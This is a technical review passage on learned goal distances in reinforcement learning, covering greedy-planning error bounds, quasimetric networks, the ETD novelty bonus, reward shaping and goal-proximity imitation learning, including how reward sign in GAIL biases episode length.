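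In any environment without randomness, an agent that always chooses the next state with the smallest distance to the goal arrives in the fewest possible actions. Let D be the distance from the current state, measured as the fewest actions that lead to the goal, and suppose D is at least 1. The first action of a shortest route leads to a state s′ from which the rest of the route takes D − 1 actions, so the distance from s′ is at most D − 1. No action can lead to a state with a distance below D − 1, because the agent could then go through that state and arrive in fewer than D actions. The smallest distance among the next states is therefore exactly D − 1, so each step lowers the distance by one and the agent arrives after D steps.

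In *Goal-conditioned Offline Planning from Curious Exploration*, Bagatella and Martius (2023) define a trap as a state that scores higher than every other state the agent could reach in one step, although a better state exists elsewhere. They prove that there are no traps when each state's score is the exact discounted probability of reaching the goal under the best policy, even if the environment is random. Without randomness, this score is the goal proximity γᴰ. Their proof that greedy steps reach the goal requires an environment without randomness, because otherwise the step with the best possible outcome may also be the riskiest.

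The proof shows that every state has a good action, but not that the agent will try it. On the pixel grid, switching a random cell usually increases both the number of steps left and the number of wrong cells. An agent rewarded based on exact step distance could still learn early on to avoid switching cells.

### Errors must stay below half a step

A learned distance is never exact. Suppose the estimate is wrong by at most e steps in every state. The correct next state is D − 1 steps from the goal, so its estimate is at most D − 1 + e. Every wrong choice is at least D steps away, so its estimate is at least D − e. The greedy choice is certain to be correct if

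D − 1 + e < D − e, which means e < ½.

Larger errors can trap the agent. Suppose it is 40 steps from the goal and can wait or advance. If the network estimates 39.4 steps for waiting and 39.6 for advancing, the agent waits forever. Both estimates are off by only 0.6 steps, or about 1.5%.

The bound is harder to meet far from the goal. An estimate accurate to within 2% meets it only up to 25 steps away, and one accurate to within 10% only up to 5. A network that outputs a proximity has a similar problem. If the proximity is 0.95ᵈ, where d is the number of steps to the goal, the last step changes it by 0.05, while the step from 50 to 49 changes it by only 0.004.

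*HIQL* (2023) trained goal-reaching agents on a fixed dataset and found that the noise in the learned values generally increased with the distance to the goal. *Navigation with QPHIL* (2024) models the noise as proportional to that distance. If each distance estimate had an independent random error with a standard deviation of 2% of the distance, an agent 50 steps away would correctly recognise a state one step closer about 76% of the time. It would almost always recognise a state ten steps closer, because the difference is ten times as large and the noise is slightly smaller. *HIQL* therefore chooses an intermediate target several steps ahead, then the actions that lead there. It picked the right actions more often than simpler methods did, especially when the goal was 50 or more steps away.

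The half-step bound is sufficient but not necessary, because a greedy agent only compares neighbouring states. If the network overestimates the distance from each of them by 5 steps, their order doesn't change. *A fast algorithm for All-Pairs-Shortest-Paths suitable for neural networks* (2023) describes such a distance. Over a wide range of settings, greedy choice using it gives the correct next node for every start and goal on the graphs tested, even where its values are inaccurate overall.

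Learned values still trap agents, even in very small environments. In *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL*, Dash (2026) trained agents on an open 8-by-8 grid without randomness and followed their greedy choices from every cell to every goal. No two cells are more than 14 steps apart and the agents had 16 steps, so exact values would have given 100% success. Success averaged 44% over 20 runs, ranging from 26% to 67%. When an agent failed, it either stopped at a wrong cell or went round in a loop.

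Many of these failures involved errors right next to the goal. For each goal, Dash counted the neighbouring cells from which the greedy move led into the goal. When at most half of them did, success was nearly always low. Short distances are easier to estimate in absolute terms, but a mistake near the goal can block every route to it.

### Looking several steps ahead

An agent can tolerate larger errors if it plans n steps ahead, carries out the whole plan and then plans again. Suppose the goal is D steps away, where D is at least n, and each distance estimate is off by at most e steps. The agent picks the reachable end state with the smallest estimate. The best end state is D − n steps from the goal, so its estimate is at most D − n + e. The chosen state's estimate is no larger, so its true distance is at most D − n + 2e. Each plan therefore brings the agent at least n − 2e steps closer,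 which is progress whenever e is below n/2. With errors of up to 3 steps and a 15-step plan, the agent gets at least 9 steps closer.

Bagatella and Martius tested planning on values learned from about two hours of simulated exploration. A greedy agent in a large maze got stuck in a corner that the network had overvalued. Planning 15 steps ahead raised success in most tasks, with the clearest gain when a robot arm had to push an object. It did not fix errors that extended beyond the planning range, which occurred in the large maze and in a task that required pressing buttons in order. Success in those two tasks rose significantly when they replaced long-range values with short-range ones combined along a path through stored states, much as topological memory chains short-range judgments.

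Reinforcement learning maximises a sum of rewards rather than only the next one. Suppose an agent waits in a state with an estimated distance of 10. The way out leads through two states estimated at 12, then through states at 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 to the goal, where the episode ends. A greedy agent stays where it is. If the reward at each step is minus the estimated distance and γ = 0.95, waiting forever is worth −200 and leaving is worth about −36, so the best policy leaves. But the agent has to cross the two states estimated at 12 during training to learn that leaving is better, and the same is true with potential-based shaping.

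### Neural all-pairs shortest paths

In *Neural All-Pairs Shortest Path for Reinforcement Learning*, Pinneri, Martius and Krause (2022) tried to improve the distance itself. Their network learns from the number of steps between states in the same episode, as in Dynamical Distance Learning. A second training term uses the triangle inequality to relate groups of three states. The agent can use the learned distance as a cost or convert it into a reward, and can learn from old experience. They report that the learned distance is robust to local minima, states where the estimate is lower than at all neighbouring states although the goal is elsewhere.

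The triangle inequality can correct step counts that are too high. Suppose the agent once took 30 steps to get from A to C, but in other episodes it went from A to B in 4 steps and from B to C in 5. The true distance from A to C is then at most 9. Lowering such overestimates can remove false barriers on the way to the goal.

The inequality cannot by itself rule out false minima, though. Straight-line distance satisfies it and still traps the agent in a U-shaped maze. Only the recorded steps can prevent this, because they show how long it takes to walk around the walls.

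## Distances that obey the triangle inequality: Episodic Novelty through Temporal Distance, 2025

Pinneri and colleagues' training encourages their network to respect the triangle inequality but doesn't guarantee that it will. Researchers can also build the inequality into the network so that it holds for any weights. *Episodic Novelty Through Temporal Distance* introduces ETD, an exploration method that uses such a network to compute a novelty bonus. Like Episodic Curiosity, ETD rewards the agent for getting many steps away from everything it has seen in the current episode.

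### A ledge and three states

An agent can step off a ledge in one move, but it may need 12 steps to walk round to a ramp and climb back. A distance in steps therefore needs two numbers for each pair of states, one for each direction. Mathematicians call a distance d a quasimetric if d(x, x) = 0, d(x, y) is positive for any two different states, and

d(x, z) ≤ d(x, y) + d(y, z)

for any three states. An ordinary metric must also be the same in both directions.

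Suppose the agent takes 1 step from the ledge to the floor in one episode and 6 steps from the floor to a door in another. No episode includes both the ledge and the door, so regression on step counts has no target for this pair, and the network could output anything. A network that obeys the triangle inequality and has learned the other two distances can't output more than 1 + 6 = 7. If the door is also 6 steps from the floor on the way back, and the floor is 12 steps from the ledge, the limit for the return trip is 18. A symmetric network that had learned a distance of 1 between the ledge and the floor would limit the return trip to 7, which is 11 steps too few.

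The inequality gives only an upper limit. If a walkway leads from the ledge to the door in 3 steps, the network has to learn this from an episode in which the agent uses it.

Myers and colleagues tested this kind of inference in a simple navigation task. They recorded four types of one-way trajectories, so many trips required joining pieces of different types. An agent using their quasimetric distance reached about 80% of randomly chosen goals, compared with about 50% for the best earlier method. One of the weaker methods used the same learned features without the quasimetric network, and another used a quasimetric network to represent a different distance, so both the network and the choice of distance seem to matter. On recorded data from a simulated ant, their method succeeded in 68% and 75% of trials in the two large-maze tasks, and no other method exceeded 54%. In one medium maze, its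 lead was only one percentage point (78% against 77%).

### The successor distance

ETD uses the distance that Myers and colleagues base on the discounted probability of arriving, which they call the successor distance. Its formula uses the discounted probability of being at y after starting from x:

p(y | x) = (1 − γ) Σ γᵏ P(the agent is at y after k steps),

where the sum runs over k = 0, 1, 2 and so on. To picture this, suppose that before every step the agent stops for good with probability 1 − γ. Then p(y | x) is the probability that it stops at y. The successor distance is

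d(x, y) = log [p(y | y) / p(y | x)].

An agent that reaches y behaves from then on like one that started there. If H is the number of steps it takes to first reach y from x, then p(y | x) is p(y | y) multiplied by the average of γᴴ, and the distance is minus the logarithm of that average.

This form explains why the triangle inequality holds when outcomes are random. Going from x to z by way of y takes at least as long as reaching z for the first time. The average of γᴴ from x to z is therefore at least the product of the averages for the two legs, and taking minus the logarithm turns the product into a sum. The argument requires that what the agent does after y doesn't depend on how it got there. The agents in the ETD experiments have a recurrent network that retains information from earlier views, so their true distances may not satisfy the inequality exactly.

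ETD measures temporal distance under the agent's current policy rather than the optimal one, so the distance between two states can change during training.

### Contrastive training

Computing these probabilities directly would be impractical with images, so ETD trains a network to recognise which states are paired. Each training pair consists of a state x and a later state y from the same episode. The gap between them is random, with short gaps the most likely. With γ = 0.99, the setting in the experiments, the gap averages about 100 steps if the episode is long enough.

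The network gives every combination of an x and a y in the batch a score,

f(x, y) = c(y) − d(x, y),

where c is a separate network that sees only the later state. The loss for the pair (xᵢ, yᵢ) is

−log [exp f(xᵢ, yᵢ) / Σⱼ exp f(xᵢ, yⱼ)],

plus the same expression with the roles of x and y exchanged. If a batch has three pairs and x₁ scores 2 with its own partner and 0 with the other two, the fraction is 0.79 and the loss is 0.24. If all three scores were equal, the loss would be 1.10.

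With large batches, the best possible score is log [p(y | x) / p(y)] plus a constant, where p(y) is how often y appears as a later state. Minus this score would be a poor distance, because it depends on how common y is and isn't zero between a state and itself. But the score splits into two parts:

log [p(y | x) / p(y)] = log [p(y | y) / p(y)] − log [p(y | y) / p(y | x)].

The term before the minus sign depends only on y, so c can learn it. The term after it is the successor distance, which d has to learn because d(y, y) must be zero. For example, if p(y | y) = 0.05, p(y | x) = 0.01 and p(y) = 0.02, then c is 0.92, d is 1.61 and the score is −0.69. With γ = 0.99, 1.61 is the distance to a state that is always reached in about 160 steps. ETD discards c after training and keeps d.

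In a spiral maze test using 100 trajectories of 50 steps each, a reachability classifier recognised nearby places but gave most of the others about the same score, while the learned distance kept increasing along the spiral. When the maze had randomly coloured walls, removing c made the learned distances less accurate.

### A network that is always a quasimetric

ETD computes d with a metric residual network (MRN), which adds a symmetric part and a directed part. In the form that Myers and colleagues give,

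d(x, y) = ‖g(x) − g(y)‖ + maxᵢ max(0, hᵢ(x) − hᵢ(y)),

where g and h are learned networks that turn a state into a list of numbers. Suppose g places the ledge and the floor 1 apart, and one of the numbers in h is 0 on the ledge and 11 on the floor. Going down costs 1 + 0 = 1 and going up costs 1 + 11 = 12, as in the example.

Both parts obey the triangle inequality, so their sum does too. The symmetric part must be a straight-line distance, not its square, because squared distances can break the inequality. For points at 0, 1 and 2 on a line, the squared distance from 0 to 2 is 4, which is more than the sum of the squared distances for the two halves, 1 + 1. *NFTR* (2026) points out that a network of this kind satisfies the inequality before any training. Satisfying it is therefore no evidence that the distances are accurate.

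### The smallest distance as a bonus

At each step, the agent's bonus is the smallest distance from any earlier state in the episode to the current one:

b(sₜ) = min d(sₖ, sₜ) over all k < t.

ETD normalizes the bonuses to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, multiplies them by 0.01 in MiniGrid, and adds them to the task reward. PPO trains the policy on the sum.

Taking the smallest distance is the counterpart of taking the highest similarity, which Episodic Curiosity avoided because one mistaken comparison could make a new place look familiar. In ETD's experiments, the minimum outperformed the 10% quantile of the distances, the tenth-smallest distance and the average of the ten smallest. When the agent returns to a place it has visited once, the minimum falls to zero at once, while a quantile can keep rewarding the agent for a while, as the percentile did in Episodic Curiosity. The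 minimum is just as exposed to a single error as the highest similarity, so the result suggests that ETD's network rarely assigns small distances to states that are far apart.

Unlike Episodic Curiosity, ETD stores every state, including the one immediately before, so its bonus could never exceed one step if it measured shortest paths. The bonus can be larger because ETD's distance depends on the policy. If the agent picks an action with probability q and the action always has the same result, the bonus is at most log(1/q) + log(1/γ). This limit is equivalent to about 390 steps for an action the agent takes once in 50 times, and to one step for an action it always takes. The largest bonuses go to results that the agent seldom achieves, such as picking up a key for the first time, and they shrink as the behaviour becomes routine.

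Mohamed and colleagues describe the bonus similarly, as a reward for states that are improbable from every earlier state in the episode. They compare it with their own time-based bonus on two branches that have the same shape but different transition probabilities, and the two bonuses favor opposite branches.

### Layouts that change every episode

Many exploration tasks generate a new map for every episode. A global bonus measures novelty against everything the agent has seen in training, while an episodic bonus resets each episode. *A Study of Global and Episodic Bonuses for Exploration in Contextual MDPs* (Henaff, Jiang and Raileanu, 2023) compared them in MiniHack, a set of small dungeon tasks. The global bonus was 1/√N, where N is the number of visits during training, and the episodic bonus was 1 for the first visit in an episode. Without a bonus, agents scored close to 0. The table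 gives average rewards over five runs.

| Task | Number of maps | What the bonus counts | Global | Episodic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRoom | 1 | Positions | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| MultiRoom | 3 | Positions | 0.59 | 0.92 |
| MultiRoom | 5 | Positions | 0.23 | 0.98 |
| MultiRoom | 10 | Positions | 0.02 | 0.78 |
| MultiRoom | New every episode | Positions | 0.00 | 0.87 |
| MultiRoom | New every episode | Messages | 0.99 | 0.59 |
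| Corridors | 1 | Positions | 0.96 | 0.10 |

The global bonus fails with many maps because visits on earlier maps reduce the bonus on later ones. Once the agent has often visited the top-left corner, it gets almost no bonus for going there again, even if the goal is in that corner of the next map.

A global bonus can still work when the layout changes, as long as the things it counts have a similar value from one episode to the next. When the bonus counted the game's text messages instead of positions, it worked on maps that never repeated. Unlike a pair of coordinates, whose meaning changes with the map, a message that a door has opened means progress on every map.

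Episodic bonuses, by contrast, can fail when the map stays the same in every episode. Suppose a fixed map has ten corridors, only one of them leads to the goal, and an episode is just long enough to walk down one. Every corridor earns the same episodic bonus, so the agent has no reason to try a different one next time and has a one-in-ten chance of picking the right one. A global bonus would shrink in each corridor the agent visited, which would push it to try the others. Henaff and colleagues found that multiplying the two bonuses gave at least 0.83 in all four settings they tested, including the corridors and the changing maps.

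### Results with and without noise

The ETD experiments covered eight MiniGrid tasks in which the layout changes every episode, with five runs per method. In the hardest task, ObstructedMaze-Full, the agent has to find a key hidden in a box and move a ball that blocks a door. ETD came close to the best possible score on this task within 20 million steps. NovelD, the strongest competitor, needed about twice as many.

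NovelD combines a global novelty measure with a restriction that gives a bonus only on the first visit to a state in each episode. The purely episodic methods E3B, DEIR and Episodic Curiosity did fairly well but learned more slowly than ETD. RND, a purely global bonus, was almost useless, and plain PPO failed. The comparison somewhat favours ETD because its designers tuned it on some of the test tasks, though they also tuned the other methods and report that their NovelD results are the best published.

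Adding random noise with a variance of 0.1 to every observation made each state unique, so NovelD counted every state as a first visit and failed completely. E3B and DEIR still worked reasonably well, and ETD outperformed both. ETD can ignore fresh noise for the same reason that Mohamed and colleagues' method can.

Replacing the learned distance with straight-line distances between features from other training methods made little difference in a task with one locked door, but slowed learning in a harder maze. Removing the part of the network that lets distance depend on direction barely changed the results. These tasks are a weak test of asymmetry because most moves in them take about as long to undo as to make. *Latent Representation Alignment for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that a symmetric distance helps in some tasks.

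ETD matched or outperformed DEIR, NovelD and PPO when learning from images in a three-dimensional maze and in the survival game Crafter. It also improved on PPO in three simulated control tasks with sparse rewards. PPO alone already did well on several robot-arm tasks and a running task, which left little room for a bonus to improve the results.

ETD has no global bonus, so it is poorly suited to a fixed map like the one with ten corridors. It also assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, because otherwise the distance is infinite. The bonus itself never uses an infinite distance, since the agent has just travelled from every stored state to the current one. Teams of agents are also a problem because the number of joint states grows very quickly with team size, so *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph-Form Guided Exploration* (2026) estimates successor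 distances separately for each agent.

### Dense rewards in a quasimetric value function

Quasimetric networks can also represent the value of a state for reaching a goal. If every step away from the goal costs 1, a goal L steps away has a discounted cost of

C(L) = (1 − γᴸ) / (1 − γ),

and these costs obey the triangle inequality. A dense reward changes the costs, so the new ones might no longer fit a quasimetric network.

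*Quasimetric Value Functions with Dense Rewards* (Valieva and Banerjee, 2024) studied this for potential-based shaping. Its score is −C(estimate), where the estimate of the number of steps left is a simple distance divided by the distance covered per step. Shaping then lowers the cost of reaching the goal from C(L) to C(L) − C(estimate). The paper requires the score to be at least as high as the true optimal value, so the estimate must never exceed the true number of steps. With γ = 0.9, a goal 10 steps away has a cost of 6.51 without shaping. An estimate of 6 steps reduces this to 1.83, but an estimate of 12 reduces it to −0.66, and a quasimetric network can't output a negative distance.

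This condition does not guarantee that the shaped costs obey the triangle inequality, although Valieva and Banerjee present a proof that it does. A counterexample is a V-shaped corridor with arms of 5 steps, whose two ends are 2 steps apart in a straight line but separated by a wall. Straight-line distance never overestimates here, and it is exact along each arm, so both arms have a shaped cost of 0. The shaped cost from one end to the other is C(10) − C(2) = 6.51 − 1.90 = 4.61, which is more than 0 + 0. The 2024 proof fails because it uses shaping towards the halfway point, instead of the final goal, for the first part of a trip. The condition does guarantee that shaped costs are never negative.

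The triangle inequality also holds for a policy that is still improving if its return falls short of the best possible by at least some amount u and at most 2u, for every start and goal. The two legs of a trip through an intermediate point then fall short of their optimal returns by at least 2u in total, which covers the largest possible shortfall on the direct trip. This requirement is demanding because half-trained agents usually do much better with nearby goals than with distant ones.

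The 2024 paper also states that dense rewards meeting the condition "can only improve, never worsen" learning speed. The journal version, *Quasipseudometric Value Functions with Dense Rewards* (2025), presents this as a conjecture. Both versions test it on 12 simulated tasks with a robot arm or hand, using HER and five runs per method.

In the journal version, shaping based on the angle between the state and goal vectors significantly improved learning in four of the 12 tasks and worsened it in none. Shaping based on straight-line distance helped in one task. Adding the environments' standard dense reward, which uses straight-line distance without potential-based shaping, worsened learning in all 12. When Valieva and Banerjee switched to a different quasimetric network, the angle-based shaping significantly worsened learning in an egg-rotation task. They attribute this to settings they had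 tuned only for the original network.

They also estimated how often each score met the condition, using the values the network had learned by the end of training. The angle-based score met it at least 96% of the time in every task but one, including the egg task. The straight-line score met it only 47% of the time when the arm had to push an object, but learning on that task did not get significantly worse. So meeting the condition is a weak predictor of whether shaping helps.

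### Progress minus time spent

*Directed Temporal Representations for Offline Visual Control* uses a quasimetric to decide which recorded actions an agent should imitate. The agent learns from a fixed set of recordings. Each stretch of k steps, from state sₜ to state sₜ₊ₖ, gets the score

A = [d(sₜ, g) − d(sₜ₊ₖ, g)] − k,

which is the progress made towards the goal g minus the time spent. If five steps reduce the distance from 40 to 37, the score is 3 − 5 = −2. With exact shortest-path distances in an environment without randomness, the triangle inequality prevents A from rising above 0, and it equals 0 only on a shortest path.

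The method weights each recorded action by exp(A), capped at 20. In the experiments k is 1, so an action that brings the agent one step closer gets a weight of 1, standing still gets 0.37, and a step back gets 0.14. The agent still learns a little from poor actions but mostly imitates efficient ones.

Using the learned distance and these weights raised the success rate on four tasks compared with imitating all actions equally. The largest gain was from 68% to 100%, on reaching for a target with a two-jointed arm, and the smallest was from 95% to 100%, on moving between two rooms. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the scoring rule, because the policy also received the learned representation as an input.

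The directed part of the distance again made little difference. When the agent had to push a T-shaped block, the learned distance was longer in the reverse direction for 93% of pairs, but removing the directed part lowered success only from 90.7% to 90.0%. When the agent had to move a cube, removing it raised success from 96.0% to 98.7%.

Results were more mixed on six harder tasks. With goals 100 recorded steps away, the full method averaged 19% success, while no other method exceeded 11%. With goals 25 steps away, it led by only about one percentage point. In a maze with a point-shaped agent, it reached 11% of these nearer goals, compared with 29% for plain imitation. Yet the learned distance fell after 85% of recorded steps in that maze, the highest share in any of the ten tasks.

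## Goal proximity learned from demonstrations, 2021 to 2026

An agent that has never reached its goal has no successful attempts from which to learn its distance to the goal, but successful demonstrations can provide this data. In *Generalizable Imitation Learning from Observation via Inferring Goal Proximity*, Lee, Szot and colleagues (2021) used demonstrations to train a network to predict goal proximity and rewarded the agent for changes in the predicted proximity.

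The network learns from the demonstrated states without needing the demonstrator's actions. The survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026) classifies the method as one that learns rewards from the order of events in successful demonstrations.

Behavioural cloning, a common imitation learning method, trains a policy to copy the demonstrator's action in each state. Small errors add up until the agent reaches states that no demonstration contains, where it has nothing to copy. Another common method, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), trains a discriminator to distinguish the demonstrator's behaviour from the agent's, and rewards the agent when the discriminator classifies its behaviour as the demonstrator's. The discriminator may rely on details irrelevant to the task and therefore give good behaviour in a new situation a low score. Lee and colleagues expected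 that predicting the number of steps left would force a network to use features that matter for the task.

### Training the proximity network

A demonstrated state with d steps left gets the target 0.95ᵈ. In a 20-step demonstration, the targets rise from 0.36 at the start to 0.60 halfway and 1 at the end. Training minimises the squared difference between the output of the network f and these targets.

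This score depends on how many steps the demonstration takes. Halfway through a 40-step demonstration of the same task, the target is 0.36 instead of 0.60. Lee and colleagues write that slow and fast demonstrations give the same progress, but that would be true of a score based on the fraction of the demonstration completed, not of this one.

A network trained only on demonstrations can give any score to a state that no demonstration contains. Suppose the agent moves from a state with a score of 0.4 to one of these states, which the network happens to score at 0.9. The agent receives the increase, 0.5, as a reward, which is nearly as much as it would get for finishing the task. To prevent this, the method also trains the network on the agent's own recent states, with a target of 0. The scores of states that only the agent visits then fall towards 0, and the false reward disappears.

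The correction also affects states that deserve a high score. Suppose a state with target y makes up a share e of the demonstrated states and a share a of the agent's. The total squared error is smallest when

f = y × e / (e + a).

The score stays at y if the agent never visits the state and falls to y/2 if the agent visits it as often as the demonstrator does. An agent that imitates the demonstrator perfectly therefore halves every score, including the goal's. The method can't exempt successful episodes from this reduction because it has no task reward to identify them.

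Lee and colleagues reply that ending training early and lowering the learning rate reduce the problem. They add that even the ideal network outputs half the target, just as GAIL's discriminator ends at 0.5 for expert and agent alike. Halving all the scores preserves their order, so the agent is still rewarded for moving toward the goal.

While the agent is still learning, its visits don't match the demonstrator's, which can widen the gap between two states' scores or reverse their order. If the agent regularly reaches a state five steps from the goal but gets no closer, that state's score halves to 0.39, while the next state's stays at 0.81. The reward for the step it has not yet learned therefore grows from 0.04 to 0.43. But if the agent spends four times as much of its time in a state it must pass through as the demonstrator did, that state's score falls to a fifth of its target, and the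 agent loses reward by entering it.

### Penalising disagreement among five networks

A further safeguard discourages the agent from visiting states where the prediction is unreliable. The method trains five proximity networks, which tend to agree where they have data and to differ elsewhere. The reward is

R = f(s′) − f(s) − λU(s′),

where f is now the average of the five outputs, U is their standard deviation and λ is a constant. If the networks output 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 for a new state, f is 0.7 and U is 0.14.

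In a block-picking task, λ = 0.001 worked best among five values from 0 to 0.1. At that value, the penalty in the example is 0.00014, while one step of real progress from 0.7 earns about 0.037. A penalty this small can't cancel a falsely high score and can at most steer the agent between choices with otherwise nearly equal rewards.

### Results when the demonstrations are incomplete

In the experiments, the agent's task covered more situations than the demonstrations did. In the navigation task, the agent sees a map of four rooms on a 19-by-19 grid and moves one cell at a time. A shortest-path algorithm supplied 250 demonstrations that used only some of the possible starting and goal positions, while the agent trained and was scored on all of them. When the demonstrations covered 25% of the positions, the agent reached the goal almost every time after 2 million steps. Behavioural cloning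 reached the goal about 60% of the time and GAIL about 30%, although both also used the demonstrator's actions.

The robot arm had to pick up a block and move it to a target. A hand-written program provided 1,000 demonstrations, and the agent then practised with block and target positions that varied more widely than those in the demonstrations. It succeeded in about 80% of attempts, compared with about 40% for behavioural cloning, the best of the other methods. Its success rate varied a lot across the five runs because grasping is hard to discover. When the arm only had to push the block, the agent succeeded more than 90% of the time.

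A simulated ant had to walk to a flag from a disturbed starting pose, while the demonstrations all started from an undisturbed one. The ant succeeded 35% of the time with the proximity method and 7% with GAIfO-s, a version of GAIL that uses only single states. Behavioural cloning and GAIL did better than the proximity method, which Lee and colleagues attribute to the ant's tolerance of small errors in its actions. In a continuous maze, the best results came from a method that combines GAIL with the true success reward and hindsight relabelling, and that could easily obtain the reward there.

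### Difference rewards, penalties and online updates

Lee and colleagues compared several variants with GAIfO-s on four tasks to find out which part of the method raised success. The table gives the reported increases in average success.

| Variant | Increase over GAIfO-s |
|---|---|
| GAIfO-s with several discriminators | 19.6% |
| GAIfO-s with the uncertainty penalty | 18.4% |
| Proximity, absolute reward | 25.8% |
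| Proximity, absolute reward and penalty | 26.4% |
| Proximity, difference reward | 66.7% |
| Proximity, difference reward and penalty | 68.7% |

Replacing the absolute reward with a difference reward had by far the largest effect. The penalty added 2 points with the difference reward and 0.6 with the absolute one. With GAIfO-s, it added nothing beyond the benefit of having several discriminators. The combined gain from proximity and the penalty is smaller than the sum of their separate gains, so these averages don't support Lee and colleagues' claim that the combination is synergistic. The penalty may still matter on particular tasks, since performance in block picking was worse without it.

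The proximity network had to be updated during training. With a network trained only on demonstrations, the agent failed at block picking, and results on the other tasks were similar. Skipping the initial training on demonstrations and training the network entirely online slowed the agent's learning but did not prevent it.

General-purpose regularisation was less effective than the proximity method. Limiting how sharply the discriminator's output could change raised GAIfO-s's success rate at block picking from 1.4% to 14.6%, compared with 75.5% for the proximity method.

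### The robot hand that needed a negative reward

The difference reward did poorly in one task, turning a block to a target angle with a simulated 24-joint hand. Lee and colleagues had made the task easier by narrowing the range of starting and target angles, and they supplied 10,000 demonstrations of about ten steps each. GAIfO-s, which had failed at block picking, did well here.

They attribute this to the formula that turns the discriminator's score D into a reward,

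log D − log(1 − D).

The reward is negative whenever D is below one half. Early in training the discriminator easily recognises the agent, so D is low almost everywhere. If D is 0.05, the reward is −2.94 per step. With γ = 0.99, an agent that holds the block for 50 steps without finishing gets a discounted return of about −116, and one that finishes after 10 steps gets about −28. The episode could end early only through success, so the agent could reduce its total penalty only by turning the block correctly, even if the discriminator gave no useful guidance on how to do it.

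The difference reward creates no such pressure. An agent that keeps the block in place neither gains nor loses reward, and completing a ten-step demonstration earns about 0.4 before any halving. Lee and colleagues added a penalty of 0.005 per step, but the agent still performed poorly. A larger penalty might work, since 0.005 is about a sixth of what one step of progress earns near the start of the task.

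Another variant puts the proximity network's output into the logarithmic formula in place of D, and it outperformed both GAIfO-s and GAIL. If the agent visits the same states as the demonstrator, the output is half of 0.95ᵈ, so it never exceeds one half. The reward is then −0.85 ten steps from the goal, −0.46 at five steps, and zero at the goal. This resembles using the negative distance as an absolute reward, and it gives the agent the same incentive to end the episode.

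Lee and colleagues also report that using the proximity itself as the reward, which is never negative, worked better on this task than using the change in proximity. They suggest that it helps the agent survive longer and reach the goal. The other successful reward is mostly negative, so sign alone can't explain both successes. Both rewards depend on the current state's score rather than on changes in it, which may also have helped.

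### How the sign of a reward affects the length of an episode

Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) had identified the problem in GAIL three years earlier, in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*. The usual reward, −log(1 − D), is always positive, while the alternative, log D, is always negative. The state after an episode ends implicitly earns zero, so the first reward gives the agent an incentive to prolong the episode and the second an incentive to end it early, as in the corridor example.

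Their example has a starting state, a middle state and a goal. The demonstrator takes two steps, from start to middle to goal. Another agent goes to the middle, returns to the start, goes to the middle again and then enters the goal. An ideal discriminator gives a score of 1/2 to moves from start to middle, because each agent makes them half of the time. It gives 2/3 to the final move and 0 to the move backwards, which the demonstrator never makes. The rewards are therefore 0.69, 1.10 and 0. With γ = 0.99, the direct route earns

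0.69 + 0.99 × 1.10 = 1.78,

while the route with the loop earns

0.69 + 0 + 0.98 × 0.69 + 0.97 × 1.10 = 2.44.

The discriminator correctly identifies the useless move, but the agent still gains by making it because it can then collect the reward for a good move twice.

Kostrikov and colleagues also measured how much an agent can achieve from the reward's sign alone. They fixed the discriminator's output at 0.5, so a simulated one-legged hopper earned 0.69 for every step until it fell. The hopper reached about a third of the expert's score and outperformed behavioural cloning, although the reward contained no information from the demonstrations. On robot-arm tasks that required speed, the same positive reward function failed completely, even with a trained discriminator and 600 human demonstrations.

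Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, tested a negative reward. In MiniGrid tasks that ended only at the goal, an agent that lost 0.69 per step learned to reach the goal without any demonstrations. In other tasks, where opening the wrong door or touching lava also ended the episode, agents trained with the negative reward learned poor behaviour because any ending stopped the losses.

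Kostrikov and colleagues learn a reward for the state after an episode ends, rather than leaving it at zero. The discriminator can then detect whether the demonstrator would end the episode. Jena and colleagues object that this single extra state doesn't distinguish success from other endings, and in their experiments the approach also led to poor behaviour in tasks with several endings.

They propose log D − log(1 − D) as a neutral reward, but Lee and colleagues describe the same formula as biased towards negative values. The two descriptions apply to different stages of training. The argument for neutrality assumes a perfect discriminator, which gives every expert action a fixed reward and every other action an equal penalty. Kostrikov and colleagues point out that the reward is mostly negative early in training, when the agent's behaviour is easy to tell apart from the expert's, so agents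 often learn to end episodes early. This bias was useful in the hand task because episodes could end early only if the agent succeeded.

Researchers are still studying which function should convert the discriminator's score into a reward. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) argues that most earlier work tried to stabilise adversarial imitation learning by improving the discriminator, and examines whether a program could instead learn this function.

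Good performance with a learned distance doesn't prove that the network has learned anything useful. An experimenter can check by replacing the network's output with a constant, as Kostrikov and colleagues did. If the agent still does well, its performance is mostly due to the sign of the reward and the rules for ending the episode.

### Shortcuts the demonstrator could not take

Pushing the agent's own states towards zero assumes that the demonstrator's route is worth following, but demonstrators often have less control over a robot than its policy does. A person with a joystick may only be able to move an arm along one axis at a time, while the robot can move along all of them at once. Li, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *When a Robot Is More Capable than a Human*, introduced LfCD-GRIP, which extends goal proximity to routes such a demonstrator couldn't take.

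The simplest test is a grid in which the demonstrator moves only up, down, left and right and takes 32 steps to reach the goal, going along the top row and down the last column. The agent can also move diagonally, and its shortest route takes 24 steps. The 2021 method gives the starting state a score of 0.95³² = 0.19 and the states along the shortcut a score of 0. Leaving the demonstrated route therefore brings an immediate penalty of 0.19, and the agent then gets no feedback until it reaches the goal.

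Without discounting, both routes would earn 1 − 0.19 = 0.81, because difference rewards add up to the final score minus the initial score. Discounting makes their returns differ, and the table uses γ = 0.99. It leaves out the halving of scores on the demonstrated route, which would not change how the table's first two rows compare.

| Route | Steps | Discounted total |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrated route | 32 | 0.66 |
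| Shortcut, states scored 0 | 24 | 0.60 |
| Shortcut, scores rising steadily from start to goal | 24 | 0.70 |

The 2021 reward is thus slightly higher for the longer route. If the scores rise along the shortcut, the reward is higher for the shortcut instead, and the agent gets a positive reward from the first diagonal step. LfCD-GRIP is designed to produce these rising scores.

### Interpolating between trusted states

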